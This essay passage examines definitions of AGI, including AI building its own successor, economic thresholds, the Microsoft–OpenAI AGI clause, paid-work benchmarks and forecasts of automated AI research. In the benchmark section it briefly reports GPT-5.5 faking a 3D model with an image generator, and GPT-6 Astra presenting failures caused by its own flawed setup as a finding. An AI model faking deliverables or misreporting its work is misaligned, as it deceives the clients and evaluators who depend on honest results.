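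Under the successor definition, there is little doubt about which harness to use, because a laboratory will use the best one it has. The harness is part of the AI under test, but it matters who made it. If engineers have to rewrite it for each new model, they are doing part of the work of building the successor, so AI hasn't taken that work over. A judge running the removal test would discover this only if the test lasted long enough for the old harness to need replacing.

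### Tasks that are easy to score

Morris and colleagues warned against relying on measures that are easy to automate, since these may miss the skills people value. As they feared, benchmarks for knowledge and problem solving are plentiful in 2026, but DeepMind had to appeal for tests of social cognition. Checking whether someone has comforted a grieving friend well is much harder than checking whether a player has finished a game.

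Developers use tasks they can score both to train models and to test them. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) expected Astra to do best where answers are easy to verify and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. A high average across checkable tests is weak evidence against that prediction, because the tests leave out those open-ended tasks.

The successor definition shares this failure and may make it worse. An AI that builds its successor has to choose training targets, and it will tend to choose ones it can measure. Over several generations, each model could beat the last on every benchmark without improving its judgement in open-ended work. One remedy is to have people in many occupations use the old and new models on their own work for several weeks, without knowing which is which. This would take time and money, but far less than training the model.

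### Two systems that divide the definitions

A hypothetical AI office assistant scores 100% on the ten abilities. It remembers colleagues' names, follows a film, learns a new board game in an evening and writes a clear report. It is also a Competent AGI, because it matches the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, though not at AI research.

With a laboratory, this assistant could follow a tutorial and train a small model. But if a training run on thousands of chips started failing after three weeks, it couldn't identify whether the cause was the data, the hardware or the settings. If the researchers left, progress would stop. The assistant meets the task-based definitions of AGI but not the successor definition.

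Suppose a large group of text-only agents can run the whole laboratory. They find a model's weaknesses, then design and train its successor, which is better than anything the human researchers could have built. The agents can't see or hear, and each forgets everything when its session ends, so they use written notes to pass on what they have learned.

These agents would meet the successor definition but score at most 53% on the ten abilities, which is below GPT-5's score. They could get 40 points for knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning, two for working memory (the share for text), and eight for retrieving memories, since some of those tests involve pictures. Speed would add three points for reading, writing and arithmetic, and the remaining abilities would add none.

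Whether such agents are possible depends on how well notes can replace memory. Hendrycks and colleagues expect such workarounds to fail on tasks that last days or weeks, and building a frontier model takes months. If they are right, the agents would need real long-term memory to build one, and it would be harder to meet one definition without meeting the other. But human organisations also rely on written records to preserve knowledge when people leave, so a laboratory of agents without long-term memory might still be possible.

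*The Geometry of Benchmarks* combines both ideas in its definition. To reach its "AGI" level, a system must keep improving itself without help and show the improvement across many kinds of test. The forgetful agents could fail on memory no matter how good their successors were. The office assistant's result would depend on whether learning on the job counts as improving itself or whether the assistant would have to produce a better model.

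## Checking against economic definitions

The office assistant that can't build its successor could still be worth a great deal to employers, and economic definitions of AGI are based on that kind of value. Abilities nobody pays for don't count under these definitions, and AI research counts only as one small part of all paid work.

An "economic definition" of AGI can mean that AI is able to do most valuable work, that it is actually doing that work, or that it has changed the economy by a stated amount. AI that is able to do the work might still do little of it for years if few firms buy it.

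### What AI can do, does and changes

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI by ability, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so an AI could meet the definition before anyone had used it for such work.

The charter doesn't say how to measure "most". Suppose an economy has 60 cleaners and carers who earn $30,000 a year and 40 office staff who earn $100,000. An AI that outperformed all the office staff would cover 40% of the jobs but 69% of the wages. The charter also doesn't say whether AI outperforms a person if its work is slightly better but costs ten times as much.

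It is also unclear whether physical work counts. Fortune (2025) paraphrased OpenAI's definition as covering "cognitive tasks", but the word "cognitive" isn't in the charter. METR's *AGI* limits its definition to non-physical work but requires expert quality on projects that last for months. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "generally smarter than humans", without mentioning the economy.

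The claim that AI is already doing most of the work depends on adoption as well as ability. It is harder to check than it sounds because people and AI often share a job. If an AI drafts a contract in two minutes and a lawyer spends three hours correcting it, there is no obvious way to measure how much of the work each did.

Definitions based on the size of AI's effect don't require anyone to divide up the work. One that METR lists, suggested by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, is economic growth of 10% a year. At that rate output doubles in a little over seven years, compared with 35 years at 2%. But growth has many causes, and China's economy grew at about 10% a year for long periods without AI.

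Karnofsky's "transformative AI" also belongs among the economic definitions, since it requires a change as large as the industrial revolution. Todd likes that it includes AI that is superb at scientific research but can't do most other jobs. However, Todd says the term doesn't help anyone work out which systems will have such an effect. People might need decades to be sure a change was that large, so the term is more useful for discussing what is at stake than for judging a new model.

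### The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI

For almost seven years, commercial rights worth billions of dollars depended on when OpenAI reached AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the arrangement through the companies' announcements. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI.

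The charter's wording was too vague to settle a dispute over those rights. In December 2024 The Information reported on documents about a 2023 agreement between the companies. Under it, OpenAI would count as having reached AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion.

That figure came from the terms of an investment. If OpenAI had promised its investors half as much, the threshold for AGI would have been half as high. Profits also depend on competition. An AI that could do every office job might earn its owner very little if rivals sold equally good ones at cost, while a narrower product could earn large profits for a company with no rivals. Because the agreement concerned the ability to generate profits, OpenAI could in principle have used a sales forecast to show that it had met the threshold before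 earning the money.

Fortune reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft, which had put in more than $13 billion, reportedly feared an early declaration. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. The joint statement published by OpenAI (2025) lists what still depended on AGI, and a statement from OpenAI (2026) on April 27 shows what replaced it:

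| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | until 2032, including models made after AGI | until 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | until the panel verified AGI, or 2030 if that came first | not mentioned |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | until the panel verified AGI | until 2030, up to a total cap |
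| Access for software developers only through Microsoft's cloud | until AGI | ended |

The payments gave the two companies opposite interests in whether AGI was declared. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to the news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. A verified declaration of AGI would have saved OpenAI $2 billion for every $10 billion of revenue, at Microsoft's expense.

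A panel was a sensible protection against OpenAI declaring AGI too early, but it could not prevent a late declaration because it had no role until OpenAI made one. The statement also gave the panel no definition to apply. In February 2026, the companies said that the definition in their contract had not changed.

Under the April agreement, OpenAI's payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Verge came to the same conclusion. OpenAI said the new terms would bring "greater predictability".

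So two companies with good lawyers and detailed knowledge of the technology replaced a definition of AGI with a date and a cap. This doesn't prove the definition was unworkable, since OpenAI also wanted to sell through other cloud providers and had to offer something in return. The companies never had to apply it, so there is no record of whether it would have worked. OpenAI also gave AGI less prominence in a new statement of principles that month, as heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes.

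OpenAI's president welcomed "the AGI era" in September, when such an announcement no longer affected the payments to Microsoft. Between October 2025 and April 2026, it might have led to a review by the expert panel.

### Which work to count

More than half the people in England once worked in agriculture. Machines now do most of that work, and do it better. Farm machinery would come close to meeting OpenAI's definition if we applied it to the work of that time, even though nobody thinks a combine harvester is intelligent.

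Togelius (2024), in *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, objects that once machines can do a kind of work, the work loses much of its value and people find something else to do. Someone living a thousand years ago could not have imagined management consultants or software developers. Togelius finds it preposterous to claim that a technology will be better than people at work they invent in response to it.

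He adds that the definition depends on time and place. A language model sent back to the distant past, with a computer and a large battery, would have had little economic use, because most people spent their time on work like milking cows and harvesting wheat. The same model is worth far more in an economy full of offices, although its abilities haven't changed.

A defender of the economic definition can reply that the share of valuable work should be counted after the economy has adjusted. Farm machinery would then not qualify, because farming is now a small part of the economy. AI would qualify only if it still did most of the valuable work after people had moved into new jobs.

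In an example with invented numbers, people do work worth 100 units. AI then takes over 60 units of it, and the price of that work falls until it is worth only 40. People keep the other 40 units and find new work, which brings the total value of what they do to 160.

| | Work valued before AI | Work valued after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Done by AI | 60 | 40 |
| Done by people | 40 | 160 |
| Total | 100 | 200 |
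| AI's share | 60% | 20% |

The AI meets the definition by the old measure but misses it badly by the new one. A better AI could miss it by more. For example, if the price of its work fell to 6 units instead of 40, its adjusted share would be under 4%, even though it did the same jobs.

Counting after adjustment can therefore also give an absurd result. If AI did all the world's office work for almost nothing and people did manual work for a living, AI would account for a tiny share of the economy's value, but most people would say AGI had arrived.

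The example also assumes that AI can't do any of the new work, which makes up 120 of people's 160 units. If AI could learn 60% of that work, it would do 72 more units, bringing its total to 112 out of 200, or 56%. Togelius's historical argument is weakest here, because earlier machines left the new jobs to people only because each machine could do just a few things. A machine that learned new jobs as quickly as people did would not leave those jobs to them, and such a machine is what most people mean by AGI.

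The most informative approach would be to fix the list of work at a stated date, measure how much of it AI can do, and then test the same AI on kinds of work that appeared after that date. Farm machinery would fail the last step completely. The successor definition uses a narrower list, but that list also changes. If AI takes over coding and experiments, researchers will find other things to do, and a judge must decide whether building a better model requires those new tasks.

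### Tests of paid work

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* comes closest to testing whether AI can do a whole paid job. Its designers collected projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work, and kept 240, including architectural plans, animations, data analysis and product designs. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and produces the finished work. Three trained reviewers compare this work with the freelancer's version and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

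The best rate was 2.5% when the test came out in October 2025. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. According to Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026), Anthropic then reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

The rise reflects changes to the test setup as well as better models. At launch, each agent could spend up to $30 on a project. By July the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, and agents had better software, more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours. A second agent criticised the work until it approved the work or the money ran out. These changes make the test a fairer measure of what AI can do, but make it harder to tell how much the models themselves improved.

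An automation rate of 41.3% means that AI completed 41.3% of the projects, not that it can do 41.3% of remote work. The designers left out jobs that involve talking to clients, such as tutoring and customer service, and jobs whose results take a long time to appear. The rate also gives a $50 logo the same weight as a $5,000 building design. Half of the projects cost $200 or less, so an AI that completed only that half would have a 50% automation rate but would earn at most about a sixth of the money. Scale Labs also tracks dollars earned, which is closer to what the charter means by economically valuable work.

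Other tests of professional work give very different results. GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in the industries that contribute most to US output. Professionals compare an expert's work with a model's without knowing which is which. At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 equalled or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons. A month later, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index scored 2.5%. GDPval's assignments include the necessary background and mostly call for a document, spreadsheet or presentation, which suits a language model much better than animation does.

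In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think it is a mistake to choose a benchmark's fields by their share of the economy, because AI's effects are so uneven. Their benchmark leaves out government and real estate and covers fields such as chip design and finance. That is reasonable for tracking the best models, but it makes the benchmark less suitable for checking an economic definition, since government and real estate are part of the work AI would have to do to meet it.

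Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* reports that the best agent scored 75.5% on multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting. Astra reportedly scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded on only about one in four real job tasks in a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. The choice of jobs and the standard for success explain much of the spread, so no single percentage can represent performance on "most economically valuable work".

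The standard for success makes an especially large difference. EconoTimes' *Rox's Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* reports that most leading models averaged 85% to 91% across 36 sales tasks but fully completed only about 30% of them. An employer who needs a correct price quotation can't do much with one that is 90% correct unless someone finds the error.

Epoch AI found the same problem when it tested models on its own staff's work. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) counts that as failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one experiment, Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported those failures as an important finding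 about the models.

That mistake would be just as serious in a laboratory building a successor, so tests of paid work can reveal weaknesses that matter under both definitions.

Human reviewers are expensive, but replacing them with AI can distort the result. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its scores matched people's on older models. On newer models its scores were far too high. It gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from people. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to model in 3D. To catch this, a judge has to open the project file and look at the 3D model. The AI judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it could help track progress but not decide whether AI had reached a fixed threshold.

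The Remote Labor Index also makes it harder to use METR's time horizons to predict when AI will do most paid work. Time horizons are based on the assumption that tasks become harder for AI as they take people longer, but the Center for AI Safety found no such pattern across freelance projects. Agents could finish in minutes some jobs that would take a person hours, yet failed at others that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing a piece of music.

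The work itself has also begun to change. In November 2026, OpenAI's study with Upwork, *Work at the Frontier*, found that clients were asking for new combinations of skills and offering larger budgets for projects related to AI. The Remote Labor Index uses earlier projects from the same marketplace, so an agent could score 100% on it just as clients stop paying for many of those jobs.

### What has reached the economy

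Hong and colleagues point out that AI's effect on the economy seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark results. Some of the growth in an AI boom would happen even if nobody used AI for work. Building a data centre adds to output in the same way as building a stadium, and people spend more when rising share prices make them feel richer. A definition based on AI's economic effect should exclude this spending and count only what AI helps people produce, because a large enough bubble could otherwise meet the definition.

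Company accounts don't yet show much growth in productivity. *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage* (Linford, 2026) reports that Apollo's chief economist found flat profit margins and flat inflation-adjusted revenue per worker at 493 companies outside the seven largest technology firms. Margins could stay flat even if AI saved these companies money, since competition may have passed the savings on to customers. Flat revenue per worker is stronger evidence of weak productivity growth, though revenue could lag behind real output if prices fell.

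Evidence of AI's effect on jobs is mixed. In July 2026, Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* quoted Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, as seeing no "significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". But companies attributed more than 100,000 US job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to a count cited in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. Both claims can be true, because US employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. The count also relies on companies' explanations, and companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

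In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Tsyvinski (2026) looked for an earlier sign in job postings. The study measured each company's exposure to AI agents by how closely its share price moved with weekly use of agents across more than 400 models. Companies that were one standard deviation more exposed (a typical difference between companies) had 2.11% lower growth in job postings over the next six months and 3.20% lower over nine. After the release of a much more capable version of Claude Code, the six-month difference was 4.73%. The decline was concentrated in non-senior jobs.

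This is some of the best evidence that agents affect hiring, because exposure to AI in general showed no such relationship once the study accounted for agents. But share prices reflect what investors expect, not how much a company uses AI. Comparing companies also doesn't show the effect on hiring across the whole economy, since people whom exposed companies don't hire may find jobs elsewhere.

### Why adoption is slow

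An agent that is cheaper than a freelancer per attempt can still cost more per usable project if it often fails. Suppose an agent costs $100 per attempt, and 40% of its attempts are good enough. A client who discarded the failures would pay an average of $250 per usable project, more than the $200 a freelancer charges for the median project on the Remote Labor Index. The client would also have to spend time telling the good work from the bad.

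Correcting an AI's failed attempts may take less time than doing the job from scratch. Suppose a person needs ten hours to do a job, three hours to check an AI's attempt, and five more to repair it when it is wrong. If 60% of attempts need repair, the person spends an average of six hours per job. The company saves 40% of the person's time, but it still needs the person, and it has to reorganise the job around checking before it saves any time.

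Hong and colleagues think this could change quickly once AI goes from nearly good enough to good enough. Epoch removed one chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. If many tasks reached this point together, the economic effect could grow much faster than test scores did.

Price affects which work AI takes over first. Anthropic charged $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2 at release, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). An agent that writes 500,000 tokens on a task, roughly the figure for a researcher's working day, would cost $20 for the output, plus the cost of the text it read. That is far less than a lawyer's daily fee but too much for a job worth $15. Kan and colleagues say many tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2. A price cut can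 therefore bring AI closer to meeting an economic definition without making it more capable.

Even if AI were cheap and reliable, employers would have to change contracts, settle who is liable for mistakes and, in some professions, persuade regulators before adopting it. These delays support Narayanan's view that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

### Which threshold AI might reach first

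An AI laboratory faces far fewer obstacles to adopting AI than the rest of the economy does. It owns the model, pays the running cost instead of the retail price, and employs people who know how to use it. It could meet the successor definition by automating the work of a few thousand people, a tiny fraction of the number whose work AI would have to take over to meet the charter's definition. Todd thinks AI research could be automated before most other jobs, and that fully general AI might follow soon after.

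AI might also be able to do most remote work before it can build its own successor. Many freelance jobs need only a competent result, but building a frontier model requires good judgement about expensive experiments, so people might still decide what the next model should learn. Todd treats the automation of most remote work as an important milestone in its own right because the revenue would pay for more AI research.

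As of late 2026, AI had met neither definition. Its best score on the Remote Labor Index was below 50%, and the index excluded jobs that involve physical work or contact with clients. METR's work at Anthropic suggested that AI couldn't yet replace the researchers there. There was also no sign of economic growth reaching 10% a year.

Widespread adoption and a large economic effect would probably come after AI could do most of the work. Transformative AI is a partial exception, because a system that made a series of major scientific discoveries could transform the economy before it could do most jobs.

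### Who can check, and who gains

Outsiders can check economic claims much more easily than claims about successors. Governments publish figures on output and employment, companies publish accounts, and researchers can buy access to a released model and test it on paid work. Most of the evidence about successors is inside the laboratories.

But public data come late, and they cover only what companies release. If a laboratory kept its best model for its own research, that model could build a successor while employment and productivity figures showed nothing unusual. An economic definition would therefore be little help in warning that AI progress was about to accelerate, though it would be more useful than the successor definition for predicting whether accounting jobs will decline.

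Companies also have different reasons to claim or deny success. Under the AGI clause in its old contract with Microsoft, OpenAI would have gained from declaring AGI early. Without that clause, a declaration can still attract customers and investors, but it may also invite regulation.

Under the successor definition, safety policies give laboratories a reason to declare success late. A laboratory that finds it has crossed its threshold for automated AI research may have to add expensive safeguards or even stop development. But investors may like to hear that the threshold is near, and Anthropic told prospective shareholders in its S-1 that it might meet its own threshold imminently.

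An expert panel could help here, but the one Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on would be the wrong model because it could act only after OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI. A panel for the successor definition would need the right to inspect a company's records and reach a finding even when the company would rather say nothing.

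## Writing forecasts that depend on the definition

A date for AGI is of little use until the forecaster says what has to happen by then. On November 27, 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released a debate about how soon to expect superintelligence. One guest, the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil, gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Depending on which of these counts as AGI, a journalist could defensibly write that Erdil sees a one-in-five chance of it within about two years, or that he expects it in about fourteen.

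### Dates for automated AI research

The AI Futures Project has published the forecast closest to the successor definition. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down a lot. This milestone is the removal test with a stronger human team, since they describe it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI.

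In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the author who expected this milestone soonest, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The main reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Their most aggressive model in August had put the chance of that by November below 4%. They then used several methods to turn the finding into a date:

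| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Keep only the runs of their own model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does by itself | late 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much faster AI makes them | mid-2028 |

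The dates are close together, but most of the methods draw on evidence from the same company, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, also doubts the staff estimates. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up frontier models. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median answer was 40% of headcount, which Tadepalli converts to a speed-up of about 1.3 times. Under OpenAI's question, researchers would still have had the older model GPT-5.2, so the answer leaves out whatever that model already contributed, but 40% is still far below the 100% of headcount that a Superhuman AI Researcher would be equal to.

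Patel changed his mind the same month. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within a couple of months, and the best experts in every field soon after, by 2030. His argument starts from mathematics, where AI has solved hundreds of important problems without showing much ability to ask new ones. Patel thinks this limitation will hold back AI laboratories less than mathematicians, because mathematicians want to understand their subject, while the laboratories mostly want to know whether a training method works. This is a good reason to expect automated AI research soon, but a weaker reason to expect AI to match the best teachers, since no quick experiment shows whether a lesson worked.

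Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

In September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that he strongly expects, based on internal results, that the present speed of progress "could be sustained into recursive self-improvement". Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary of the same title, paraphrases this as an expectation of recursive self-improvement "in a few years". Pachocki's sentence has no date, and "could" makes it weaker than the paraphrase. He uses the phrase "the next few years" in the following sentence, where he predicts that systems will probably "increasingly drive their own development" if AI continues on its current path. That prediction could come true if AI did more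 of the work every year but never took it over.

Erdil also gave a 10–20% chance of a "software-only singularity" over the next three years. In this scenario, AI uses a fixed stock of chips so well that it delivers something like ten years of progress in six months. The successor definition doesn't require progress that fast, so his probability of AI meeting it may be much higher.

### Dates for broader ability

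Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. They describe it both as AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and as AI that can automate all white-collar work. These standards differ because most white-collar jobs don't require a top expert. Tadepalli treats this milestone as superintelligence, while Mowshowitz also uses that word for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

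According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives a one-in-three chance that, without any slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

Surveys have produced much later dates. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 published AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task. The median answer was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. For the full automation of labour, the median was 2116, down from 2164. That question asked when machines could do every occupation, whether or not employers used them, although Sarma and colleagues say the milestone also requires economic deployment. A machine that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every occupation too, so the two dates should be close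 together, but they are 69 years apart. Changing the wording in other ways, while keeping the definition fixed, moved the answers by 10 to 15 years.

The newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year survey of experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events). In its first results, from 2025, the experts expected 23% of the panel to say at the end of 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best matched the state of AI. In that scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the panel's June 2026 survey, which asked about AGI directly.

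| Forecaster | Forecast made | What has to happen | Probability | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | AI alone beats the best human AI researchers without AI | "likely" | end of 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | Nov 2026 | AI fully automates AI research | just over 50% | end of 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | Nov 2026 | AI fully automates AI research | under 50% | end of 2027 |
| Patel | Nov 2026 | AI matches the best human AI researchers | none given | about 2028 |
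| Erdil | Nov 2026 | software-only singularity | 10–20% | late 2029 |
| Pachocki | Sept 2026 | recursive self-improvement | none given | none given |
| Christiano | Nov 2026 | superintelligence could overthrow the government | 1 in 3 | late 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% | end of 2027 |
| Erdil | Nov 2026 | an intelligence explosion makes AI better than any expert | about 20% | end of 2028 |
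| Patel | Nov 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | none given | 2030 |
| LEAP experts | 2025 | panel members choose the "rapid" scenario | 23% of the panel | end of 2030 |
| Erdil | Nov 2026 | full automation | 50% | 2040 |
| AI authors | 2023 | machines outperform people at every task | 50% | 2047 |
| AI authors | 2023 | machines can do every occupation | 50% | 2116 |

Forecasters would still disagree somewhat even with perfect definitions. Kokotajlo and Erdil discussed the same event, an explosion that makes AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the probability above 50%, while Erdil put it at about 20%. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

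The date of a forecast matters too, because people who answered in 2023 had not seen coding agents. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. This is a reason to discount the older surveys, though being right about 18 months of progress doesn't prove that someone can predict when research will be automated.

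Several of these forecasts also assume that nobody slows AI down. Suppose a forecaster thinks a slowdown has a 20% chance, and gives a milestone a 55% chance without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one. The overall probability is 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 10%, or 46%. A reader who compared the 55% with another forecaster's overall probability could mistake the difference for a disagreement.

### The gap between the milestones

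Forecasters often estimate when AI will automate research, then add the time they expect it to take to become broadly capable. In April 2025, for example, Lifland started with a median of 2030 for a superhuman coder and added a year.

The November figures imply a much shorter gap. Someone who gives a Superhuman AI Researcher a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 50% chance, must think there is about an 83% chance (50/60) that the second arrives by then if the first does. This is because AI that beats top experts at virtually everything would almost certainly be superhuman at AI research too.

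Kokotajlo expects a short gap because he thinks automated researchers would quickly fix weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data. Tadepalli replies that people with longer forecasts usually dispute this step. They think AI will still need data from fields outside AI research, which takes time to collect, and METR's findings about Anthropic don't bear on that. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects superhuman engineering of large computing systems within a few years but doesn't think it will make models dramatically different in nature, and on that view the gap might never close.

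Here is an example with invented probabilities. Two forecasters agree that AI will automate AI research at the end of 2027 with probability 40%, at the end of 2028 with probability 20%, and at the end of 2029 with probability 10%. The remaining 30% covers later dates and never. They disagree only about the gap:

| Gap until broad ability | Chance of broad ability by end of 2030 | Year the chance passes 50% |
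|---|---|---|
| Always 1 year | 70% | 2029 |
| Always 3 years | 40% | 2031 |
| Always 10 years | 0% | 2038 |
| 50% 1 year, 30% 3 years, 20% 10 years | 47% | 2031 |
| 20% 1 year, 30% 3 years, 50% 10 years | 26% | 2037 |

The 47% is the total probability of every combination of start year and gap that finishes in time. After a 2027 start, a gap of one or three years is short enough, which gives 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. After a 2028 or 2029 start, only the one-year gap is short enough, which adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. With the longer gaps in the last row, the median is six years later, even though the two forecasters give the same forecast for when AI will meet the successor definition.

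A general slowdown both delays the start and lengthens the gap. The "AI 2027" scenario went from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, a year of events takes about 18 months, so the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July they had raised their estimate to about 75%, which would shorten the period to 16 months. This method assumes that everything slows by the same proportion, but the wait for data from hospitals or factories may not.

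### How existing questions define AGI

Metaculus, a site where people submit probabilities and receive scores for accuracy, has two well-known AGI questions, both from 2020. The "weak" one requires a single system to pass a kind of Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old Atari game. The "strong" one requires a system to pass a harder Turing test, pass tests of knowledge and programming, and use a robot to assemble a complicated model car.

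Neither question includes AI research in its criteria. A laboratory could replace its whole research staff with agents and still not meet the strong question's criteria because it had no suitable robot. Specific tests can also go out of date. The weak question's Turing test is modelled on the Loebner Prize, a contest that has since ended, so anyone resolving the question has to decide what would have won it. Even so, Sarma and colleagues report that estimates based on such criteria, including those that involve robots, have fallen from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025.

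Forecasters can also answer a different question from the one asked. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance on Metaculus to parity between human and machine intelligence by 2040. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that he read this as roughly AI that beats top experts at everything, although the question might resolve earlier. The same history gives his median for high-level machine intelligence as about 2050 in early 2020. That November, it gives a median of 2030 for a "point of no return", after which people could no longer change how things turned out. That point might come well before machines match people at everything, so some of the 20-year drop may come from the change of milestone.

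LEAP's 23% caused a public dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented it as the probability of rapid progress, but a critic known as titotal pointed out that the panel had answered a different question, about what share of the panel would call progress rapid. The right answer to that question is 23% if AI in 2030 is certain to be a borderline case that 23% of the panel will call rapid. It is also 23% if there is a 23% chance that everyone will call progress rapid and a 77% chance that no one will. The institute corrected its wording, as recorded in the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. The panel also has a separate set of questions on AI research, which the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes.

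Even with a precise measure, a forecast depends on where the threshold is set. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) extrapolates the revenue of frontier AI companies, then about $20 billion a year and growing about 4.1-fold annually, and reaches $100 trillion around the end of 2031. It adds that nobody knows how much revenue would count as AGI. On the same trend, revenue would reach a threshold of $1 trillion in late 2028 and one of $10 trillion in mid-2030.

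### A forecast question for the successor definition

A poor version would be:

> Will AI be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028?

An enthusiast could say that AI already built its own successor when GPT-5.3-Codex helped to create itself, while a sceptic could deny this for as long as people pay for the electricity. A better-worded forecast has to specify six things.

A forecasting question should first specify which jobs the AI must do. These should include the work of everyone who affects what the new model learns, including the outside experts who write practice tasks. The AI can use anything people finished before the project began, since requiring it to recreate every dataset people have made would be excessive. Once the project begins, it has to produce new material itself.

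A forecast needs a limit on human direction that a judge can check in a log. People may supply a written goal, a budget and access to computers, and may stop the project. They may not suggest experiments, choose between results or repair a failed run. Stopping a project and restarting it with advice counts as help.

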